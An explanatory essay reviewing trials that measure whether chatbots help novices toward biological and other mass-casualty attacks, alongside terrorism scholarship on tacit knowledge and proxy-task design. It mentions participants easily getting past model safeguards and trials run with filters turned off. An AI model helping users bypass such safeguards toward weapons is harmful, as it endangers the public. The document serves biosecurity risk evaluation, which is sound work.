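In all these trials people wrote plans or protocols, and nobody carried them out. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested hands-on work by asking employees who had never done laboratory biology to make harmless bacteria produce a marker molecule. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better, but with about ten participants the difference could easily have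 been chance.

Hong and colleagues then ran a much larger laboratory trial for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the chatbot arm and 76 to the internet arm.

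The participants had five harmless tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. These tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from scratch. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and a list of materials that included some they did not need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them so that the staff who tested them could not tell which group they came from.

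Both arms could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or send messages. The researchers also blocked AI summaries in the control arm's search results, so that arm was meant to have no generative AI and no help from other people. Four of its members later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants in the chatbot arm could use the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. At the start these included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available in the last few weeks of the trial.

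The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the chatbot arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) did so. If two more people in the chatbot arm had finished, that arm would have had the higher completion rate.

| Outcome | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
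| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval for the difference includes zero, but the interval for the main ratio is so wide that chatbots could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had chosen its sample size assuming that 18.8% would finish without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than expected, and so few people finished that even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

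The best evidence of uplift comes from the task of keeping cells alive, at which 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, among whom 79.7% succeeded with chatbots and 62.5% without. But leaving out people who dropped out weakens the benefit of random assignment, because having a chatbot might affect who gives up. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if chatbots had no effect on any of the tasks, there would be up to a 19% chance that at least one result would look significant.

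Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they planned only after seeing the results. They estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three central tasks, the modelled ratio was 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the model used results from all the tasks to compensate for how few people finished the whole sequence. That is sensible if chatbots help with different tasks to a similar degree, but the DNA task results suggest that they may not.

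The chatbot arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If more people in one arm get started, that arm will probably stay ahead for several steps without any further help from the chatbots.

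Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had chatbots came to rate them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Biology problems on a computer

A second study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Researchers at Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight tests. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology. They worked on written and multiple-choice questions for two months, sometimes with chatbots and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Most of them did one computing task, which could take up to 13 hours.

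Novices with chatbots did better on seven of the eight tests. Overall, their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high as those of novices without chatbots (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The average score on a virology test was 5.1% without chatbots and 27.7% with them, and on a test about human pathogens it was 10.4% without and 41.3% with. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with few participants.

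Novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had experts' scores. The experts, who had the internet but no AI, averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. They outscored the novices on a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the comparison was unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The extra time could explain some or all of the novices' lead over the experts, but not their improvement with chatbots, since they had just as long when they worked without them.

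Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with chatbots. Many novices would have done better by copying the right model's answer, though they had no sure way of knowing which model was right. Neither group was good at judging its own work. When people with chatbots said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without them.

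The exception among the eight tests was a long virology problem. People without chatbots scored 58.2% on it and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. This probably raised the baseline greatly, because the control group no longer had to find the paper. It suggests that much of a chatbot's value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. However, the result comes from only one problem with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

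The study has several other limitations. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, not a random one. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using chatbots than most novices. A few found questions from two of the tests online, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers but could not check whether they did. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in odds, but the exact figure could easily be wrong.

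The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with chatbots had little difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, so the figure includes people who never mentioned any difficulty.

### Laboratory protocols and full attack plans

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar effect on written work. In one study, non-experts wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). How many more people succeeded depends on the baseline. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 34% would have done so with AI. If 50% had, it would be 82% with AI.

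UK AISI has also watched novices work in a laboratory. It reports that they can succeed at hard tasks when they have a language model, but it gives no baseline. It also reports that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may only be because keen people both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between how much people used chatbots and whether they kept their cells alive.

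The Amazon trial, published in July 2026, is the main exception to the pattern of large effects on written tasks. Its biology part had 139 participants, each with at least one relevant college course but no biology degree. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Gupta and colleagues compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who had only a search engine. The graders did not know which plans the model had helped with.

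Biology showed the least uplift of the four weapon types and did not meet the study's test for material uplift. In their most pessimistic set of ratings, experts gave the biology plans written with the model's help average chances of 7% of delivering the weapon and 2.6% of causing mass casualties. The test was strict, partly because it corrected for the number of comparisons, so a smaller but real benefit would not have met it.

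### Why the results differ

The kind of task is probably the main reason the Active Site trial and the Scale AI study had such different results. Better models cannot explain the difference, because the two were done at about the same time and used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A correct answer from the chatbot is enough to complete a task when the task is a question on a screen, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the instructions, which takes tacit knowledge that text conveys poorly.

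In a long task, bad advice on one step may also leave a person no more likely to finish, even if the advice on the other steps is good. In the Active Site trial, chatbots seemed to help people work with cells and produce the virus, but the central sequence of tasks also required them to assemble DNA, and the models often gave wrong advice about that. Models that UK AISI tested alone had a similar weakness. They could retrieve pieces of DNA sequence but struggled to put them in the right order.

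That weakness may not last, because newer models have overtaken all those in the trials up to 2025. GPT-4 was already old when the Active Site trial began, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 too. In January 2024 OpenAI found mild, inconclusive uplift from GPT-4, but by September its tests showed that a new model, o1-preview, was significantly more useful than Google search to trained experts planning an attack. A laboratory trial takes so long to run and analyse that its results describe an earlier generation of models. The Active Site result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a chatbot today.

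People's skill with chatbots also matters. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training beforehand, yet 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, even though many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Novices may also miss a wrong answer or fail to think of the right follow-up question. This could be why experts gained more than students in OpenAI's trial, although the groups were too small to be sure. Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with experts, who might be the first people a chatbot could help to do something dangerous.

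The trials also differed in their safeguards. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to help, so RAND measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. OpenAI gave its experts a less restricted version of its model, and Active Site had the filters turned off. Those two trials come closer to measuring how much help someone could get by bypassing a model's safeguards or by using an equally capable open-weight model.

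Finally, most of the trials were too small to detect moderate effects. Larger trials are possible. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which UK AISI commissioned to test whether AI helps less skilled people with cyberattacks. But even that number would be far too low for a task that few people finish. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a chatbot and chatbots double that rate, researchers would need about 350 people in each arm for a 90% chance of detecting the effect with the test Active Site used. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had, and each of them would need eight weeks in a laboratory.

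## How far is having the information from being able to attack?

A person who knows how to carry out an attack still needs money, materials and a place to work. They need enough practice to do each task properly, and they have to hide what they are doing from family, neighbours, shopkeepers and the police. They also have to stay committed for weeks or months, and then go through with the attack. Even the laboratory trials in biology tested only practical skill, because the organisers provided the workplace and materials and nobody had anything to hide.

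Al-Qaeda's leaders once met a sympathetic scientist and saw a sketch of a nuclear bomb, but a better sketch would not have helped them without the fissile material that any such bomb needs. They boasted of having this material, but according to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the boast was almost certainly false and the group had very likely bought radioactive waste.

### Manuals and practice

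Michael Kenney, an American terrorism researcher, uses two Greek words to separate what a manual can teach from what it can't. *Techne* is technical knowledge that holds anywhere and that people can write down in clear steps. *Métis* is the practical skill a person gains by doing something repeatedly in a particular place. A driving manual can explain which pedal is the brake, but people learn how hard to press it on a wet hill by driving. Métis includes both tacit knowledge and local knowledge, such as how to find a flat in a foreign city.

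Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing Islamist militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that militants learned to shoot, build bombs and watch targets mostly through hands-on training from other militants. Secrecy made this training harder because many plots kept their members apart, so beginners had little contact with anyone experienced.

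Kenney's article for the National Institute of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), contrasts two plots in Britain. Doctors were behind the failed car bombings of 2007 in London and Glasgow. The men who bombed London's transport network in 2005 were, in Kenney's words, petty criminals, and they killed 56 people, including themselves. Kenney credits their success largely to their knowledge of the country they grew up in. But the doctors lived in Britain too, so the training that two of the 2005 bombers got in Pakistan may explain more of the difference, though nobody can be sure from only two plots.

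The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better example of missing local knowledge. Al-Qaeda first chose two veterans of Afghanistan and Bosnia as pilots. They struggled to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish flight training, so the group turned to men who had lived in Germany for years. A chatbot is good at translating and explaining how to rent an apartment, so it could supply part of what Kenney calls métis, though it could not give anyone practice flying an aircraft.

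Kenney also describes a dilemma in which plotters have to practise to become competent, but practice exposes them to the police. Some trainers let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, which is safer for the group but leaves the students with almost no experience. Inexperienced plotters make mistakes that an alert officer can notice.

A chatbot could ease this dilemma without teaching anything new, by reducing the number of practice sessions a plotter needs. If each session carried a 5% chance of alerting someone, ten sessions would have a 40% chance of exposing the plot, and five would have a 23% chance. Researchers who run uplift trials should therefore count how many attempts each person needs, as well as how many people succeed.

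Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) concludes that the internet is good for spreading techne, or abstract technical knowledge, but not much use for passing on experience. That was a fair description of manuals and videos, which are the same for everyone. It may be less true of a chatbot that can respond to what a learner has just done.

### Experts who had the instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, found a similar gap among people with far more training than most terrorists. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that biological weapons are slow, difficult and expensive to develop, and that programmes rarely achieve their goals, however much they spend.

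One of her examples, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive written instructions from the Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site, and the whole transfer took five years.

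Her explanation is that written instructions leave out several kinds of knowledge. Scientists have personal skills, some unconscious, that others learn by working alongside them for a long time. A team also has knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. On this view, a chatbot with access to every document from the Russian institute would still lack much of the knowledge the plant in Kazakhstan needed.

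In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people to train them. American scientists told her that they had needed about two decades. She also asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. This is a reason for caution about expert forecasts of uplift, because an expert may forget how much a beginner doesn't know.

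*Barriers to Bioweapons* also examines the smaller, secret programmes of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a collection of reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), Philip Egert lists the weaknesses they shared. All three chose people for loyalty instead of skill, made decisions out of fear, organised the work to avoid detection and had leaders who did not understand what was possible. Iraq's regime, for example, replaced professional scientists with party loyalists.

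A chatbot cannot make a dictator welcome bad news, but it might let a group manage with fewer specialists, which would leave fewer people who could go to the police.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, praises the book but points out that it never defines success. A weapon that falls short of an army's requirements can still kill a great many people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. South Africa's programme, which the book counts as a failure, supplied death squads with assassination weapons. Terrorists do not need a weapon that meets military standards, so the record of state programmes may make their task look harder than it is. But those states had money, laboratories and legal protection that terrorists lack.

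### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had resources that few terrorist groups can match. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. One of its senior members was a medical doctor, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology.

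The cult wanted to bring on the apocalypse. Its biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the Center for a New American Security's news summary of its own study.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult. The head of the biological programme had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the work required. About a dozen people at the top carried out the attacks themselves and even drove the trucks. They also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The cult once went ahead with an attack even though its own tests had found that the material had no effect.

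Fear of the police also set back the cult's weapons work. In 1990 officers arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. The cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Egert says the cult also lost practical knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. According to the study, the Japanese police were remarkably lax, yet even their occasional attention made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

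Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Bleek agrees that they are harder to make than people often suggest, but thinks Aum's incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent.

A chatbot could have told Aum's leaders that they had put the wrong specialist in charge, or that they should stop after a failed test and find out why it failed. But they could have worked that out without one, and people who ignore their own test results might also ignore a chatbot. Bleek also thinks that each obstacle that stopped the cult had several more behind it, so overcoming one would probably have led only to the next.

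Aum was determined enough to keep returning to these weapons after repeated failures. Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda, by contrast, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

### Four steps

An invented example shows what better information is worth when an attacker also has to do other things. The attacker must find a workable method, get the materials, make the weapon, and carry out the attack without being stopped. The chances of success are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds 0.9% of the time:

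0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.009

A chatbot now raises the chance of finding a workable method from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The attack succeeds 1.62% of the time:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0162

The chatbot makes both the first step and the whole attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed. Yet the absolute uplift is only 0.72 percentage points, or about seven extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. The difficulty of the other steps is therefore good evidence that the absolute uplift is small, but not that the relative uplift is small.

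The calculation changes if success depends only on the hardest step. This could happen if the steps all demand much the same qualities, such as patience and care. The 20% of people who can manage the hardest step can then manage all the others too, so 20% succeed overall. A chatbot that makes the first step easier lets more people start, but the extra people all drop out later. The table follows 1,000 attempts under each assumption.

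| Attempts still going after... | Independent steps, no chatbot | Independent steps, chatbot | Weakest step decides, no chatbot | Weakest step decides, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding a method | 500 | 900 | 500 | 900 |
| getting materials | 150 | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| making the weapon | 30 | 54 | 200 | 200 |
| carrying out the attack | 9 | 16 | 200 | 200 |

Researchers could tell the two models apart by measuring what share of the people who complete the first step also complete the second. If the steps are independent, 30% of those who find a method go on to get the materials, with or without a chatbot. If the weakest step determines the outcome, the share falls from 60% without a chatbot to 33% with one, because the extra people the chatbot helped through the first step cannot manage the second. A trial with a harmless multi-stage project could measure this if researchers recorded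 everyone's progress at each stage.

Researchers could also help half the participants in each arm with the hardest stage, for example by having an expert do it for them. If success depends only on the hardest stage, the chatbot should make no difference until other people's help has made the later stages easier than the first.

Records of real plots could provide a rougher check, because the models predict failures in different places. If the steps are independent, some people who make a weapon will still fail to use it, while in the weakest-step version above, everyone who makes one manages to use it. But police often stop a plot before anyone can see where it would have failed, and quietly abandoned plots leave no record.

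*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed models or data on how access to biological information raises the risk of real harm across all the steps of an attack. The later laboratory trials have measured a few of those steps, but not whether attackers could keep the work secret, pay for it or bring themselves to go through with it.

Both models also assume that information affects only the first step, which may be wrong. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, argues that some knowledge also helps people get materials and equipment. If the chatbot also raised the chance of getting materials from 0.3 to 0.45, the attack would succeed 2.43% of the time, which is 2.7 times the original rate. If the chatbot instead helped only with the first step, and using it halved the attacker's chance of avoiding the police, the attack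 would succeed 0.81% of the time, slightly less often than without a chatbot.

The other barriers also may not stay as high as they are. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny of RAND as saying that obstacles such as access to laboratories are breaking down. In the independent model, doubling the chance of getting materials would double the chatbot's absolute uplift to 1.44 points, even if the chatbot had not improved.

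### Can a chatbot teach a practical skill?

A manual gives every reader the same text. Someone whose bread keeps coming out flat can describe the dough to a chatbot, send a photograph of the loaf and ask what went wrong. The chatbot can suggest a cause, propose one change and look at the next loaf. A good teacher does much the same, and this coaching could replace some of the practice for someone who has no teacher.

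In their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey make the most direct case that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people think. They argue that AI companies' safety assessments rely on this barrier too much and so underestimate the danger. They divide supposedly tacit skill into smaller abilities, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can describe each in words. They found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in conversations about producing a live virus in a laboratory, though accurate advice is not in itself uplift.

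Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned enough from the internet to make a large bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, explains that besides following instructions, Breivik had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey regard this work as more complex than the laboratory procedures for animal viruses. If they are right, persistence can sometimes make up for a lack of training.

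But Breivik did all of this without a chatbot, so the case is evidence of a high baseline, at least for an unusually determined person, and not of uplift. The example was also chosen because the attack succeeded. The Ohio cell, which could not understand the material it had collected, would have supported the opposite conclusion.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey define it as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so anything a model explains is no longer tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as tips that nobody has written down yet. In her view, explaining a technique does not give the reader the skill. A beginning swimmer who has been told exactly when to breathe still needs weeks of practice to do it properly.

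She also argues that novices cannot tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. This is a serious problem when mistakes are hard to see, dangerous or expensive, but less of one when a learner can test the advice within minutes, for example by running a computer program. Chatbot coaching should therefore work best on tasks that give quick, clear and harmless feedback. Making a weapon in secret usually gives little such feedback, since a mistake may injure the maker or go unnoticed until the weapon fails.

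In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and then failing many times. Written instructions may tell the reader to do something "gently", but only practice teaches how gently. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated slightly, and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry were enough for most of the tasks it described. Either could be right about a particular task, which is a good reason to test novices instead of asking experts how hard the work is.

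Olvera expects the barrier to weaken. AI systems can already comment on video of someone's laboratory technique, so a learner no longer has to know which details to mention. Automated laboratories could remove the need for manual skill. For now, specialists have to set them up for each new kind of work. But even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to pass on.

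### Knives, explosives and CBRN weapons

Almost everyone already knows how to use a knife or drive a car, so a chatbot can add very little about how to carry out a knife or vehicle attack. Explosives require more knowledge, and CBRN weapons more still, so a chatbot could provide more uplift. But both also require materials that are harder to get, more practice and a longer period of secrecy.

The table below extends the four-step example to compare them. All the figures are invented, and "everything else" stands for the materials, skill, secrecy and nerve an attacker needs besides a workable method.

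| Type of attack | Knows a workable method | Manages everything else | Succeeds now | Succeeds with perfect information | Ratio | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife or vehicle | 98% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 1.02 | 1 |
| Explosives | 50% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2 | 0.9 |
| CBRN | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0025% | 0.05% | 20 | 0.0475 |

Perfect information multiplies the chance of a successful CBRN attack by 20 and raises that of a knife attack by only a small proportion, but the knife attacker gains the most percentage points. Neither column measures harm. If a successful attack kills two people with a knife, ten with explosives and 10,000 with a CBRN weapon, perfect information adds 0.02 expected deaths per knife attempt, 0.09 per explosives attempt and 4.75 per CBRN attempt.

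The order reverses if there are 1,000 knife attempts and 100 bombing attempts for every CBRN attempt. The extra deaths are then about 20 from knife attacks, 9 from bombings and 5 from CBRN attacks. Ranking these dangers therefore requires estimates of how often people try each kind of attack, and those are very uncertain for CBRN weapons because attempts are so rare.

Information may also help more with some CBRN weapons than with others. Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum, said that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas biological work requires a hands-on feel. If he is right, written help should be more useful to a trained chemist than to a biologist, although the chemist also needs less of it. The result of a trial in one field may therefore not predict the result in the other.

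Terrorists choose their methods partly by how likely they are to work. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, argue that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and readily available tools to sophisticated ones. They note that al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious ability to use them. Egert argues that a group that could attack soon with ordinary explosives has little reason to spend years on a biological weapon that may never work.

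A chatbot could affect which attack someone attempts as well as whether it succeeds. If it persuaded someone to attempt a complicated attack instead of a simple one, that person might fail where they would otherwise have succeeded. If it talked them out of an unrealistic plan, as al-Qaeda did with Padilla, it could make them more dangerous without giving them any technical information. Even a knife attacker, who needs no instruction, might get help choosing a target. A trial that assigns everyone the same method and target would miss all these effects.

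## Can the same trials be run for bombings, shootings and attack planning?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares people with and without a chatbot on a conventional terrorism task, such as planning a bombing or a shooting. Researchers have concentrated on biological and other CBRN weapons and on cyberattacks, which terrorists rarely use. Mouton and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial of biological attack plans, cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon. The trials focus on biology mainly because a successful attack with a disease could kill far more people than a bombing.

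The closest work on ordinary attacks comes from NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. In *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people through the website Prolific to study how people use AI to think up harmful ideas. Hunter and Elson, two members of the same team, describe studies on how people gather information from chatbots while thinking up such ideas. Studying how people use a chatbot is different from measuring how good their ideas would have been without one.

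Parts of two CBRN trials bear on conventional attacks, because every attacker has to organise the attack and avoid the police. In RAND's trial, security experts scored the operational side of each plan separately from the biology. Teams with one model beat the internet-only team in three of the four scenarios and tied in the fourth. If that model made no difference, teams using it would still win all three untied comparisons one time in eight. Teams with the other model won once, lost twice and tied once. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues found that people who revised a chemical plan with the model improved its operational side by almost enough to count as material, while the science showed no uplift. Neither result is strong evidence, but together they suggest that a trial of ordinary attack planning is worth running.

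### Harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a bomb. They could ask for a written plan, as Amazon did for CBRN weapons, but a plan for a conventional attack is in one way more dangerous. Somebody might act on a plan for a vehicle attack the same afternoon, while a CBRN plan would take much more work to carry out. Setting the exercise in an invented town would help, though the attack method might work just as well in a real one.

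The usual answer is a proxy task, a harmless task that demands the same skills. One researcher running a cybersecurity trial worried about this approach in an interview with Paskov and colleagues: if the task isn't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the resemblance with numbers. Experts would rate both tasks on 18 features:

- four about the thinking involved, such as complexity and how much expertise it takes
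- six about fields of knowledge, such as chemistry and programming
- four about resources, such as tools and coordination with other people
- four about risk, such as how easily someone could detect the work

A formula then turns the ratings into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most for the threat in question.

Besides a high score, researchers would need to show that similar tasks produce similar uplift. They would measure a chatbot's uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether a large uplift on one goes with a large uplift on the other. Since nobody can safely measure uplift on the dangerous task, they would have to test pairs of harmless tasks and assume that the same relationship holds when one of the tasks is dangerous.

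In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the real task is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity score is 0.78, from which Vaccaro and colleagues calculate an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Despite this score, the two tasks differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four risk features, compared with at most 0.2 on each of the first 14 features, where ratings in this example run from 0.1 to 0.9. A bomber has to avoid detection, so a proxy with the same gap in risk would leave out much of the difficulty.

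The 88% also depends on values that Vaccaro and colleagues assumed for illustration. With those values, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. They also use two different standards for validity. In the main text, a valid proxy needs a correlation above 0.5, which means its results explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6% of the variation.

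Checking even the weaker standard would take many trials. Researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from chance with reasonable reliability, and every task needs its own trial. For a correlation of 0.5, about 30 pairs would be enough.

Until somebody pays for that, the best available check is to ask people who know the real task. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that, before the trial starts, researchers survey specialists about the quality of the proxy and record what each result would imply. For a bombing, investigators and bomb-disposal officers could rate the proxy without telling the research team how any device works.

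Several proxies are better than one, because an attack requires several kinds of skill. Building an unfamiliar object from parts could stand in for making a weapon, and organising a surprise party for planning in secret. Much of the difficulty of a shooting is getting a gun and being willing to use it. No harmless task measures that willingness, so a trial could cover little more than the planning. The same expert also warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on the others.

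### Who can stand in for a terrorist?

RAND's trial shows how much the choice of participants matters. Its main comparison used 12 teams of three researchers. Ideally, each team had a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one.

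RAND also set up three extra teams, all of which had the same model and worked on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The gap between the lowest and highest of these three scores is about 18 times the difference between having a model and not having one.

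The top score is somewhat inflated. Four experts graded that plan instead of eight, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also credit the team's grasp of the biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model.

Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a chatbot. The scores support that, but they don't show whether a chatbot helps weak teams more than strong ones, because none of the three extra teams had an internet-only counterpart.

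Many people worry about weak teams. In an online discussion of the study, one reader asked whether a result from RAND researchers applied to terrorists, who are notoriously incompetent. Another replied that the essay behind the claim of incompetence mainly argues that terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible. If the second reader is right, a trial that grades plans by expected casualties measures something many terrorists aren't trying to achieve. Mouton and colleagues accept that their participants may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers.

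A trial of conventional attacks should recruit well beyond universities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos paper, predicts that most trials of this kind will use college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. Employees of AI companies are a worse choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, notes that they may have more technical skill than many attackers.

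Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find enough suitable participants. Except in the nuclear part, they excluded anyone without relevant training because they judged that such people could not act on the model's guidance. That rule would be a mistake in a trial about bombings, because Breivik built his bomb without any scientific training.

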